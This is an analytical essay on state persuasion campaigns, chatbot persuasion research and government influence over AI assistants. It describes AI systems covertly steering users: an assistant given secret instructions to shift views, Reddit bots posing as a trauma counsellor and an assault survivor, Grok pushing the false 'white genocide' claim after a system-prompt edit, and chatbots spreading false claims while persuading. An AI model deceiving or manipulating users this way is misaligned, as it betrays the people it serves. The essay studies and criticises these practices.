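Secrecy also damaged groups that had something useful to say. In written evidence to a parliamentary committee, the academics Miller and Massoumi argued that the close ties between RICU and two organisations, Inspire and FAST, undermined claims that such groups were independent. Even if their staff believed everything they published, audiences now had reason to wonder who had written it. CAGE, which campaigns against counter-terrorism policies, called for an independent audit of the programme's ethics and cost.

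The Home Office has been slow to disclose details of even old work. Middle East Eye's *UK government fighting to keep details of counter-extremism radio shows secret* describes how the department cited national security in refusing a request from Faisal Qureshi, a film researcher, for information about a radio programme broadcast nearly ten years earlier. The original press release had mentioned Home Office funding but not RICU or Prevent. Qureshi pointed out that researchers could not assess whether drama works against radicalisation without studying it.

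### The family statements of June 2026

RICU returned to the news in June 2026, after unrest in two cities. In Southampton, people had protested and rioted over the death of Henry Nowak, an 18-year-old stabbed by Vickrum Digwa. Police handcuffed Nowak as he lay dying because Digwa had falsely accused him of racial abuse. In Belfast, disorder followed an attack that put Stephen Ogilvie in hospital. Both families appealed for calm. The Police Service of Northern Ireland issued the Ogilvies' statement, which also praised migrants' contribution to healthcare and hospitality. Many social media users concluded that the state had written it.

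The *Mail on Sunday* then reported that RICU had written or heavily influenced both families' statements to stop them inflaming tensions. The report relied on one anonymous government source, according to spiked's *Is the government using grieving families to push pro-migration propaganda?* (2026). Spiked thought the claim at least plausible, partly because Nowak's father, Mark, had called his son "inclusive", which it considered a bureaucrat's word. That is poor evidence, since plenty of people use the word. Mark Nowak also criticised the officers who had arrested his son, which a government scriptwriter would have had little reason to include.

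The family later said in an ITV documentary that they had "worked hard" to keep politics out of Henry's story, White reports in *Family of Henry Nowak criticise political exploitation of his murder*. His father said the political response did not fit the family's values. These comments make it likely that the sentiment was the family's own, though officials may still have helped with the wording.

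Adler (2026), a former Metropolitan Police detective who worked in counter-terrorism, offers a more ordinary explanation. After a serious attack, police assign the family a liaison officer, who supports them but also reports to the detective running the case. The officer talks to the family about how a public statement might affect a trial, usually after a briefing from press officers who want to calm things down. Adler had no inside knowledge of the Ogilvie case, but he thinks somebody almost certainly polished the family's words this way. He doubts the security services were involved.

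Advice that protects a trial serves both the family and the state, but advice to praise immigration would not serve the family. A shocked family may find it hard to tell which kind they are getting from an officer they depend on. Politicians can also use a family's statement in political arguments. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, used the Nowaks' plea to attack Nigel Farage in the House of Commons for urging the public to respond with "pure, cold rage". If officials had shaped such a plea, a minister quoting it would be using a bereaved family's authority to support the government's own message. The police could address most of these concerns by publishing their guidance for liaison officers and saying when press officers have helped to draft a statement.

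Adler believes that the government manages public feeling after attacks. He cites a contingency planner who told Middle East Eye that the government wants "controlled spontaneity", meaning vigils, posters and visits by imams that look like the public's own response. He thinks messages have become a substitute for policing because forces lack the officers to contain riots in several places at once. Northern Ireland, for example, had to fly in 200 officers after the Ogilvie attack. This is one former detective's opinion, but it would explain why sincere officials keep using methods that look sinister when they become public.

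### Pathways and Amelia

A campaign can go wrong even when it is run openly. Shout Out UK, a media literacy organisation, used money from Prevent to make Pathways, an online game for teenagers, for councils in Hull and the East Riding of Yorkshire. The player makes choices for Charlie, a college student. In one scene, Charlie sees a video claiming that Muslim men are getting emergency housing ahead of British veterans, and has to decide how to react. In another, a purple-haired classmate called Amelia invites Charlie to a protest about the "erosion of British values". Bad choices can lead to a Prevent referral.

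In January 2026, newspapers reported that the game warned children they could be treated as potential terrorists for questioning mass migration. Matteo Bergamini, the founder of Shout Out UK, replied that the game did not say such questions were wrong, and that teachers were supposed to use it alongside other lessons.

Bergamini is right about the game's explicit message, which is that groups recruit people through their grievances and that teenagers should be careful about what they share and join. But the critics are right that a pupil might draw a different lesson. The game presents going to a protest and sharing videos as steps towards a counter-terrorism programme, though going to a protest is lawful and so is sharing most videos. Without a good teacher to explain that the danger lies in the group behind the protest and not in its subject, a pupil might conclude that people who complain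 about immigration get reported.

Users of X then adopted Amelia as a heroine and used AI image and video generators to show her waving the Union Jack and denouncing immigration. Within about a week they were publishing thousands of posts a day. An official campaign had given its opponents a likeable mascot, and free software let them make far more pictures of her than Shout Out UK had.

Most of the people sharing the images were probably never the game's intended players, so the episode does not show that the game failed in classrooms. The episode is a good example of what Collier and colleagues call "blowback". They had already recommended in 2023 that police and their partners spend more on evaluating that risk. A trial with a few dozen sceptical teenagers might have shown that Amelia was the most appealing character.

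### The Redirect Method

Adverts targeted by interest reach many people who have no connection with extremism. A search is better evidence of what someone is looking for, because they have just typed it in. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, developed the Redirect Method on this basis with Moonshot, a British company that counters online extremism, and other partners.

The campaign starts with a list of search terms that suggest sympathy for a group rather than curiosity about it, such as its slogans or the names of its propaganda outlets. It then buys adverts that appear when people search for those terms. The adverts link to a playlist of videos that undermine the group's claims, including testimony from defectors and footage of miserable conditions under its rule. Jigsaw used existing videos because it expected viewers to distrust any made for the campaign. In an eight-week pilot aimed at Islamic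 State sympathisers, about 320,000 people watched a total of half a million minutes of video. The Canadian government later funded its own version.

Those figures come to about a minute and a half per person. Todd Helmus and Kurt Klein of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, assessed American campaigns in 2018 and found that people clicked on the adverts about as often as on ordinary commercial ones. They could not tell whether the videos changed what anyone believed. Nobody knows how many viewers were extremist sympathisers and how many were watching for other reasons, such as studying the subject.

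The method is partly hidden, since nobody tells searchers that the adverts are meant to change their minds. But it leaves the original search results in place and doesn't require anyone to record names. A government could easily make it more open by stating on the playlist who paid for it. The method would be much more intrusive if the police received a list of people who had clicked.

### Whether counter-narratives work

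All these campaigns rely on counter-narratives, messages designed to weaken the appeal of an extremist idea or group. *Counter-narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (2020), a systematic review by Sarah Carthy and colleagues for the Campbell Collaboration, covers 19 studies of them. The messages reduced some risk factors, including hostility towards other groups, but did not reduce people's intention to act violently.

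That result is only weak evidence against the messages, because most participants were ordinary members of the public with almost no violent intent to reduce. But it leaves governments without evidence for the effect they most often promise. In their 2020 paper *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS? Yes, but Not for Their Target Audience*, Jocelyn Bélanger and colleagues looked more closely at susceptible people. They found that the messages reduced support for ISIS on average but could increase it among the participants most at risk.

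If so, a broad campaign may mainly reassure people who were never going to join, while irritating a few who might. Better targeting would not solve this, because it would deliver the message more efficiently to the people it backfires on.

AI can also answer each hostile post individually. In *Generative AI May Backfire for Counterspeech*, first circulated in 2024, Dominik Bär, Abdurahman Maarouf and Stefan Feuerriegel tested this on 2,664 X users who had posted hateful content. Some users received a reply that a language model had written for their post, others received a standard message, and a control group received nothing. The replies either appealed to empathy or warned about the consequences of online abuse. The researchers then checked whether users deleted the post and whether their later language became less toxic.

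The standard warning reduced hate speech, but the tailored replies did not and may have made matters worse. A reply that engages with someone's exact words may invite an argument, whereas a short warning reminds them that other people can see what they wrote. The warning was thus closer to pressure than to persuasion, and writing it didn't require AI. The same warning from a government account might discourage hate speech more, but it would probably also frighten people whose posts were merely rude about the government.

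## Persuasion by conversation with a chatbot

Unlike an advert, a chatbot can answer a person's objections for as long as they keep typing. More than 100,000 people have taken part in the experiments described below. Universities ran them, in two cases with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Most of the experiments measured how far a chatbot can shift opinion, not whether it can prevent disorder.

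### How to make a chatbot persuasive

A chatbot's operator writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users normally don't see. A sentence or two in this prompt can be enough to make the model persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told ChatGPT to win people over to the consensus among academic economists and to "strategically select your arguments, tone, and style to maximize persuasiveness". They let ChatGPT come up with the arguments but told it not to invent evidence.

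If an event is too recent for the model's training data, the operator also has to supply the facts. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, gave their chatbot a summary of news reports. The summary separated confirmed facts, disproved rumours and open questions such as a gunman's motive. A ministry could write such a summary in an afternoon, and could just as easily list an embarrassing truth as a disproved rumour.

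Operators with more technical skill can also train a second model to pick the chatbot's most persuasive replies. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would shift opinion most. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one this model rated highest. This made a small, freely available chatbot model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one of the time, so a government would not need a technology company's help.

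### Points and standard deviations

Researchers report persuasion in several units that are easy to confuse. Suppose people rate the statement "the police handled the riots fairly" from 0 to 100. Their average rating is 50, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings spread around the average) of 25 points. If a chatbot raises the average to 59, opinion has moved by 9 points, or 9 ÷ 25 = 0.36 standard deviations. A shift of 0.034 standard deviations would be only 0.85 points.

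Percentage points usually describe a share of people. If 40 per cent support a policy before a conversation and 61 per cent support it afterwards, support has risen by 21 percentage points. A modest change in average opinion can change that share a lot when many people start close to the line between opposing and supporting the policy. A 7-point fall in average belief may mean that everyone became slightly less certain, rather than that 7 per cent of people changed their minds.

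### Why a conversation beats a leaflet

In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by AI. Conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than the message with one model and 52 per cent more persuasive with another. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

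The researchers attribute much of the effect to the amount of information a chatbot provides. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling models to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than that basic instruction. Giving them personal information about the listener added less than half a point, which fits the earlier finding that tailored messages do no better than generic ones.

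A contest between AI and skilled human persuaders supports this explanation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics and paid them to prepare. AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it only tied with the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then. The limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

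*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Instructions to use information helped most models in the 2025 British study but nearly halved the effect of GPT-5 in a later one. Given how large the British study was, conversation probably does have an advantage, but the size of that advantage depends on the model and the instructions.

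Persuading people with a mass of claims also reduces accuracy. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to use information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and that participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

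Few people can examine 37 claims in a conversation lasting about 14 minutes, which weakens the case for treating an openly labelled chatbot as ordinary persuasion. A ministry that used such a chatbot against misinformation could end up spreading more of it.

### Rumours after an assassination

Costello and colleagues tested chatbots in conditions like those a government faces after an attack. Their first experiment began three days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024 and involved 472 American adults who suspected a conspiracy. The second began six days after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and involved 1,042.

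The researchers assigned about half of each group to a chatbot that tried to talk them out of their theory. A quarter read a list of 15 facts with sources, and the rest debated with a chatbot whether cats or dogs make better companions. The persuasive conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. They reduced people's belief in their own theory by 7.0 points out of 100 after the Trump shooting and by 7.5 after Kirk's murder, compared with the cats-and-dogs group. The list of facts, which resembles an official press release, reduced belief by only about one point.

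The Trump result is more surprising because almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives. The chatbot relied less on evidence than chatbots had when discussing older conspiracy theories, and more on urging caution and asking people what would change their minds. That approach would have been useful after the Southport attack, when police could not release many of the facts. But the conversations did not increase trust in the official explanation of the Trump shooting, although they did after Kirk's murder, when officials could explain more.

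A chatbot can also be confidently wrong about breaking news. In 34 conversations from the second experiment, the chatbot told people that Kirk had not been murdered. The researchers acknowledge that some suspected conspiracies are real. A chatbot instructed to argue against every suspicion of a cover-up would try to talk people out of the correct ones too.

After the Kirk conversations, the researchers also asked participants whether their own political side was justified in using violence, threats or harassment. Average support was 12.1 out of 100 among those who had discussed their theory and 12.0 in the cats-and-dogs group. The chatbot had no measurable effect on support for violence, but support was so low that there was little to reduce.

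It is also unclear whether the conversations protect people against the next rumour. Participants in the Trump experiment were less suspicious about a second attempt on his life two months later. But in the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, people who had talked to the persuasive chatbot were just as suspicious as the others about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan.

### Sympathy for refugees

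Governments worried about riots may want to reduce hostility as well as correct rumours. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of conversation, in which a chatbot interviewed people about their own values, encouraged empathy, corrected misconceptions or led a role-play. In the role-play, participants imagined leaving home or arriving at a border, and described what they thought and felt.

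Among 554 people in Britain, the role-play increased support for helping refugees by 9.7 points and support for policies that favour them by 5.7 points, compared with a chat about cats and dogs. It increased support for helping refugees by 7.5 points more than a flyer did. Correcting misconceptions had no detectable effect. Among 250 people in Kenya, the role-play increased support for helping refugees by 12.6 points, and correcting misconceptions increased it by 6.9 points.

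A second British experiment, also with 554 people, included a survey two weeks later. The role-play group still gave more favourable answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The role-play lasted twelve rounds, twice as long as the other persuasive conversations. But in the first experiments, its effect on support for helping refugees largely remained after the researchers adjusted for time spent.

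Participants became more willing to help refugees, but none of the conversations changed what they thought of refugees themselves, such as how warm or trustworthy they seemed. That might be enough for a charity raising money, but it is a poor result for a government hoping to make neighbours less hostile to an asylum hotel.

The researchers suggest that governments could use such conversations. The role-play is not obviously manipulation, because the participants knew they were talking to AI and compassion is a fitting response to people fleeing danger. But a story about one refugee's journey leaves out much of what voters need to weigh when deciding how many people to admit. A government that used the role-play to win support for its own asylum policy would be practising population management, even if everyone knew who had paid for the chatbot.

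Simulated contact with political opponents may do more to reduce hostility itself. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats and Republicans spent five minutes asking a chatbot about immigration while it played a typical member of the other party. They then had to choose between talking to a real opponent and reflecting on death, each for three minutes. Participants had to go through with their choice, which makes it a better measure of hostility than a survey rating.

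### Different models and different directions

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models from 2025 in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The chatbots increased support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for lower university fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. They moved opinion on the minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advert from an earlier study. The videos lasted no more than a minute, so part of the chatbots' lead may reflect the extra time people spent talking to them.

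In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The companies' safeguards did little to prevent this, since a model refused to argue its side in only one conversation.

All the models were more persuasive when arguing for the two policies, both of which Democrats tend to favour. Claude moved people by 26.2 points when arguing for them and by 11.8 when arguing against them. But the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view, so the two arguments reached different people, and opponents of the policies may have been easier to persuade. The difference therefore does not prove that AI is better at making liberal arguments.

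Chatbots can also move voters during an election, when opinions are firmer. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, chatbots supporting either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris moved voters towards the candidate they liked less. The American experiment involved more than 2,000 adults. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. Effects in Canada and Poland were larger. Chen and colleagues caution that the comparison with adverts relies on earlier experiments with different participants.

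### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all of these experiments, researchers recruited people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of a chatbot that was secretly set up to persuade people while they used it for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for about four weeks before the test began.

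For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version of the assistant with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. For people who opposed the idea, the instructions told the assistant to "gently guide the conversation toward supporting it", at most once per conversation and only when the subject fitted. The others used an ordinary version. At the end of the eight weeks, 632 of the people who had used the ordinary version were assigned one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

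The covert version moved views by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. When the researchers treated one survey question as a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, the covert version shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably consistent with the data, were −1.6 to 3.7 points for the covert version and 16.9 to 24.9 for the open conversation, so the covert version's shift is indistinguishable from zero. Some of the 21-point shift came from supporters who became neutral, because the researchers counted neutral answers as votes against the payment.

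The assistant could present the argument to the covert group only when a conversation offered a suitable opening, which seldom happened. Only 1.8 per cent of conversations concerned economic problems, and 4.5 per cent concerned everyday money or work. After five weeks the argument had reached only a third of the group. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics to discuss, which raised the final figure to 60 per cent. Immigration came up in 0.3 per cent of conversations, so a covert message about asylum seekers would normally have had even fewer openings, though probably more during a riot.

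Even among people who encountered the argument because of the instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, so lack of exposure does not fully explain the weak result. A covert conversation typically contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings to raise the argument encountered it more than twice as often as those who gave it few, but they were no more persuaded.

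Even this restrained approach made people slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it. A government that made a popular assistant push harder would be more likely to get caught. However, the study tested one modest instruction on one issue, and participants knew beforehand that they might encounter persuasive information. Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned follow-up survey because the initial effect was very small, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

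### The bots on Reddit

Covert persuasion is easier where people have come to argue. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost four million people who post opinions and invite others to challenge them. Every post therefore gave the bots an opening to argue. Users award a "delta" to replies they find convincing.

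*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the method. For each post, AI generated 16 possible replies and picked the best, which appeared after a random delay to make it look human. For some posts, another model first inferred the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past activity. These personalised replies earned deltas 18 per cent of the time, ordinary AI replies 17 per cent and human comments 3 per cent. Over four months, no user suggested that AI had written the experiment's replies.

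These success rates are less reliable than those from the randomised surveys. The bots replied to 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded more than half because they were later deleted. Users can also award a delta for a good point without lastingly changing their minds.

The bots' invented identities were a more serious deception than the undisclosed use of AI. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers gave the arguments more weight because they seemed to come from personal experience. Like the undercover personas sold to American police, the bots were manipulative even where their arguments were sound.

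Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but warned the lead researcher. The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had recommended changes, but that the committee's decisions were not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, the researchers agreed not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews that would involve online communities beforehand.

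### How far each method could move a country

The effect of a persuasion campaign on national opinion depends on both its strength and its reach:

**Average shift = share of adults reached × average shift among those reached**

Suppose 10 per cent of adults have one open conversation with a persuasive chatbot, and 60 per cent use an assistant that someone has covertly tilted. With the estimates from Velez and colleagues, the sums are:

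| | Open conversation | Covertly tilted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of adults reached | 10% | 60% |
| Shift among those reached | 21 points | 1 point |
| Average shift across all adults | 2.1 points | 0.6 points |
| Range, using the 95% intervals | 1.7 to 2.5 points | −1.0 to 2.2 points |

The 1-point figure is an average that includes people who never encountered the argument, so the share in the second column should count everyone who uses the assistant. The open campaign would have a larger effect even with a sixth of the reach, but it would be harder to carry out because, in a country with 50 million adults, five million would have to sit through a political conversation, and the researchers had to pay their participants.

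The advantage would also shrink with time. If 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month, as in the 2025 British study, the 2.1 points would fall to between 0.8 and 0.9. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months in the 2026 study, an initial shift of 12.9 points had fallen to 1.9. The same proportional decline would reduce 2.1 points to about 0.3. A covert assistant could keep repeating its message, but weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no sign of the effect building up.

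A government would probably shift opinion by less than 2.1 points, even at first. Velez and colleagues had the chatbot argue against whatever each person believed, so it could change the mind of anyone with an opinion. A government pushing one policy would spend many of its conversations on people who already agreed. If they made up half of those reached and did not move, the average shift would be about 1 point. The open conversation also moved supporters of basic income more than opponents (0.42 standard deviations compared with 0.22), so a government promoting the policy would be trying to persuade the group that moved less. Its critics could also use the same models to argue back.

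### Changing beliefs and preventing violence

A shift of a point or two could decide a close election, but it may have little effect on disorder. Rioters are a tiny part of the population, and average opinion can shift without any of them changing their minds. The people most likely to attack an asylum hotel may be among the least likely to discuss it with a government chatbot. Velez and colleagues emailed nearly five million voters to recruit 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand. A seven-minute chat would attract more people than a study lasting months, but they would still mainly be people willing to talk.

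Distrust would make the audience harder to persuade as well as harder to reach. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a chatbot is less persuasive when people think it is politically biased. Studies have not found that a message becomes less persuasive when people are told it comes from AI. A government might therefore lose little persuasive power by admitting that it uses AI but much more by putting its name on the chatbot, which gives it a reason to hide its involvement.

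Rioting began in Southport the day after the attack, whereas Costello and colleagues needed at least three days to begin testing their chatbot. Even if one had been ready in time, someone who was 80 per cent sure that the false name was the killer's would still have been 73 per cent sure after a 7-point fall. Someone who accepted that the name was wrong could still have been angry enough about the murder of three girls to join a crowd.

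Chatbots can sometimes change what people do. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children. A conversation with AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers increased it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Giving away part of a bonus right after a conversation is also much easier than staying at home when friends are going to a riot.

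Correcting a false accusation can protect the people accused, so it is worthwhile even if it prevents no violence. But a government that claims to be preventing violence needs evidence that it is doing so. For a service such as ThroughLine's planned deradicalisation chatbot, that would mean running a trial with people who already sympathise with political violence and checking months later what they had done.

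## State influence over what AI assistants say

A government could influence the AI assistants people already use without needing a chatbot of its own. It would reach far more people that way, including many who would never use a government chatbot. Companies shape their assistants' answers at several points, and a government could put pressure on them at any of these points.

### How companies shape an assistant's answers

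Developers first train a model on an enormous collection of text and decide what to leave out. They can drop pages that contain certain words or come from certain websites, or use another model to remove material on a particular theme. Censorship at this stage has the deepest effect, because a model cannot repeat facts it has never encountered unless someone supplies them later. It is also the most expensive kind. Ball and Hackemann (2026) compare the methods in *Position* and point out that substantially changing the training text means retraining the model from scratch.

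The developers then train the model to answer in a particular way. In a common method, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers adjust the assistant until its answers score well with that second model. Some companies have an AI system judge the answers against written principles instead. A company can change what counts as a good answer by choosing different raters or rewording the principles. The trained behavior stays with the model wherever it runs, although users can sometimes get around it by wording their requests cleverly.

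The hidden system prompt is much easier to change, and a new sentence in it takes effect immediately. Companies also run filters that check the user's question or the assistant's answer. *Financial Times* journalists saw a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught the finished text.

Many assistants search the web before they answer, and the companies that run them can favour some publishers and exclude others. An assistant can therefore summarise its sources accurately and still give a one-sided answer. During a riot that follows an attack, a rule that favours official sources might keep out reports that misname the attacker, but it might also keep out a local reporter's story that gives the right name before the police confirm it.

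### What an outsider can detect

Anyone can test an assistant by asking matching questions about two political parties, repeating them in another language or comparing the answers with those of a rival assistant. These tests can reveal a slant, but rarely its cause and almost never who asked for it. The effort ratings below follow Ball and Hackemann, except for search sources, which they do not rate.

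| Where the company acts | Effort needed | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Very high | Gaps in knowledge, but seldom the reason for them |
| Training on feedback | Moderate to high | A consistent slant or pattern of refusals, but not the raters' instructions |
| System prompt | Very low | A sudden change in behaviour, but the wording only if it leaks or the company publishes it |
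| Filters | Low to moderate | Refusals, especially when an answer appears and then vanishes |
| Search sources | Usually low | The pages cited, but not the pages excluded |

Omissions are harder to find than refusals because a tester must already know the missing fact. A slant may also be accidental. Researchers have found Western models giving censored answers in Simplified Chinese, apparently because Chinese censorship had shaped the training text available in that language.

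### Grok and "white genocide"

In May 2025 Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began raising the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja, 2026) notes that Musk had helped bring the theory into the mainstream. Ball and Hackemann trace Grok's behaviour to its system prompt and treat the change as a deliberate promotion of Musk's politics. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised to publish its prompts.

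Under either explanation, a small edit was enough to make a widely used assistant push a political claim. People noticed quickly because Grok brought up South Africa when nobody had asked about it. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

Crude instructions can also have unintended effects. Later in 2025, Grok produced antisemitic replies and praised Hitler after xAI told it to be more "politically incorrect". A ministry that persuaded a company to add an instruction about calming community tension could not be sure how else the instruction would change the assistant's answers.

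More restrained steering may have less effect. In the eight-week covert persuasion experiment, a discreet instruction barely changed opinions, though slanted answers to people's own questions may be more effective.

### How a democratic government can apply pressure

A democratic government usually cannot edit a private company's system prompt, so it has to give the company a reason to change it. It can pass a safety law and fine companies that break it, or refuse to buy models that do not meet its conditions.

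A state can also apply informal pressure, which leaves less evidence. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes a new process between the White House and AI companies that could influence how companies develop advanced AI. Many details of the process are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers how AI assistants answer political questions.

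Companies also know that a dispute with the government can hurt them. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, a "supply chain risk". FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that the Pentagon kept the label in September 2026 even after the commerce secretary indicated that the company and President Donald Trump were "in tune". The label gives other suppliers a reason to avoid disputes with the government, though it is not evidence of pressure over what Claude tells the public.

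A gentler method is for a government to pay for training text, computing power or a national model, and attach conditions to the money. The purpose may be harmless, such as making an assistant work well in Welsh. In China, however, the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, has developed a "mainstream values corpus", a collection of text that party leaders consider safe for training Chinese models.

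### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles, set out in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Under "truth-seeking", models must put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the visibility condition by disclosing its system prompt or similar documents. If it breaks the contract and does not fix the problem, it can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

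Trump's order responded to real errors, including those of an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. Officials who rely on an assistant for facts have good reason to want it to be accurate. But the only ideology the order named was diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it defined to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers study both, so an accurate answer may have to discuss them.

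Mitra and colleagues regard the order as an attempt to "strong-arm" companies into following Trump's ideology. This plausibly describes the motive but overstates the order's legal force. The order covers only federal purchases, lets companies comply through disclosure, and advises the government to be "hesitant" about regulating models in the private market. Its stated justification is accuracy, not preventing disorder, but a government could just as easily attach conditions in the name of social stability.

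In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Every seller has to provide a usage policy, a summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may, but don't have to, ask for system prompts, the types of content that filters block, the results of bias tests and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. The required documents might therefore not include an instruction like the one that altered Grok. Hickok (2026) criticised OMB for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

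The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, first proposed stricter terms in a draft contract clause from February 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft would have barred assistants from refusing government requests on the basis of a company's own policies. It repeated the ban on partisan judgements but left out Trump's exception for judgements that users request or can see. It would also have allowed testing of models against benchmarks that the government did not have to disclose, so a company could have failed a neutrality test without learning the questions.

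Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a revised draft. The version GSA issued in the autumn is milder in most respects. It drops the ban on partisan judgements and asks companies to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, Will reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". It can also suspend a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the company dealt with the problem.

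In *‘Hallelujah’*, Will (2026) collected reactions to the changes. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, greeted them with "Hallelujah" and said they reflected how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the clause to "force the hand of a vendor", though less easily than before. GSA replied that it had been "highly collaborative" and had taken comments into account.

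McSherry's worry seems justified, because a company that does not know what will count as ideological has an incentive to guess what the current administration dislikes. The Pentagon has told its buyers that the White House rules are mandatory and given them template contract language to adapt (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

None of these rules requires a company to change the assistant it offers the public. A separate system prompt for government users might be enough to comply, and would be cheap. If complying required different training, the company would have to maintain two models or give everyone the government's version. Ball and Hackemann warn that companies facing such costs may apply the strictest rules they encounter to all their users.

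### Britain's proposals on illegal content

Britain regulates some chatbots through the Online Safety Act, and on 8 December 2026 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport opened a consultation on bringing more of them under it. The department's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) explains that the Act already applies to chatbots that search the internet or let users share content, but not to standalone chatbots that do neither. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, AI-generated posts that users share on social media already face the same rules as posts written by people.

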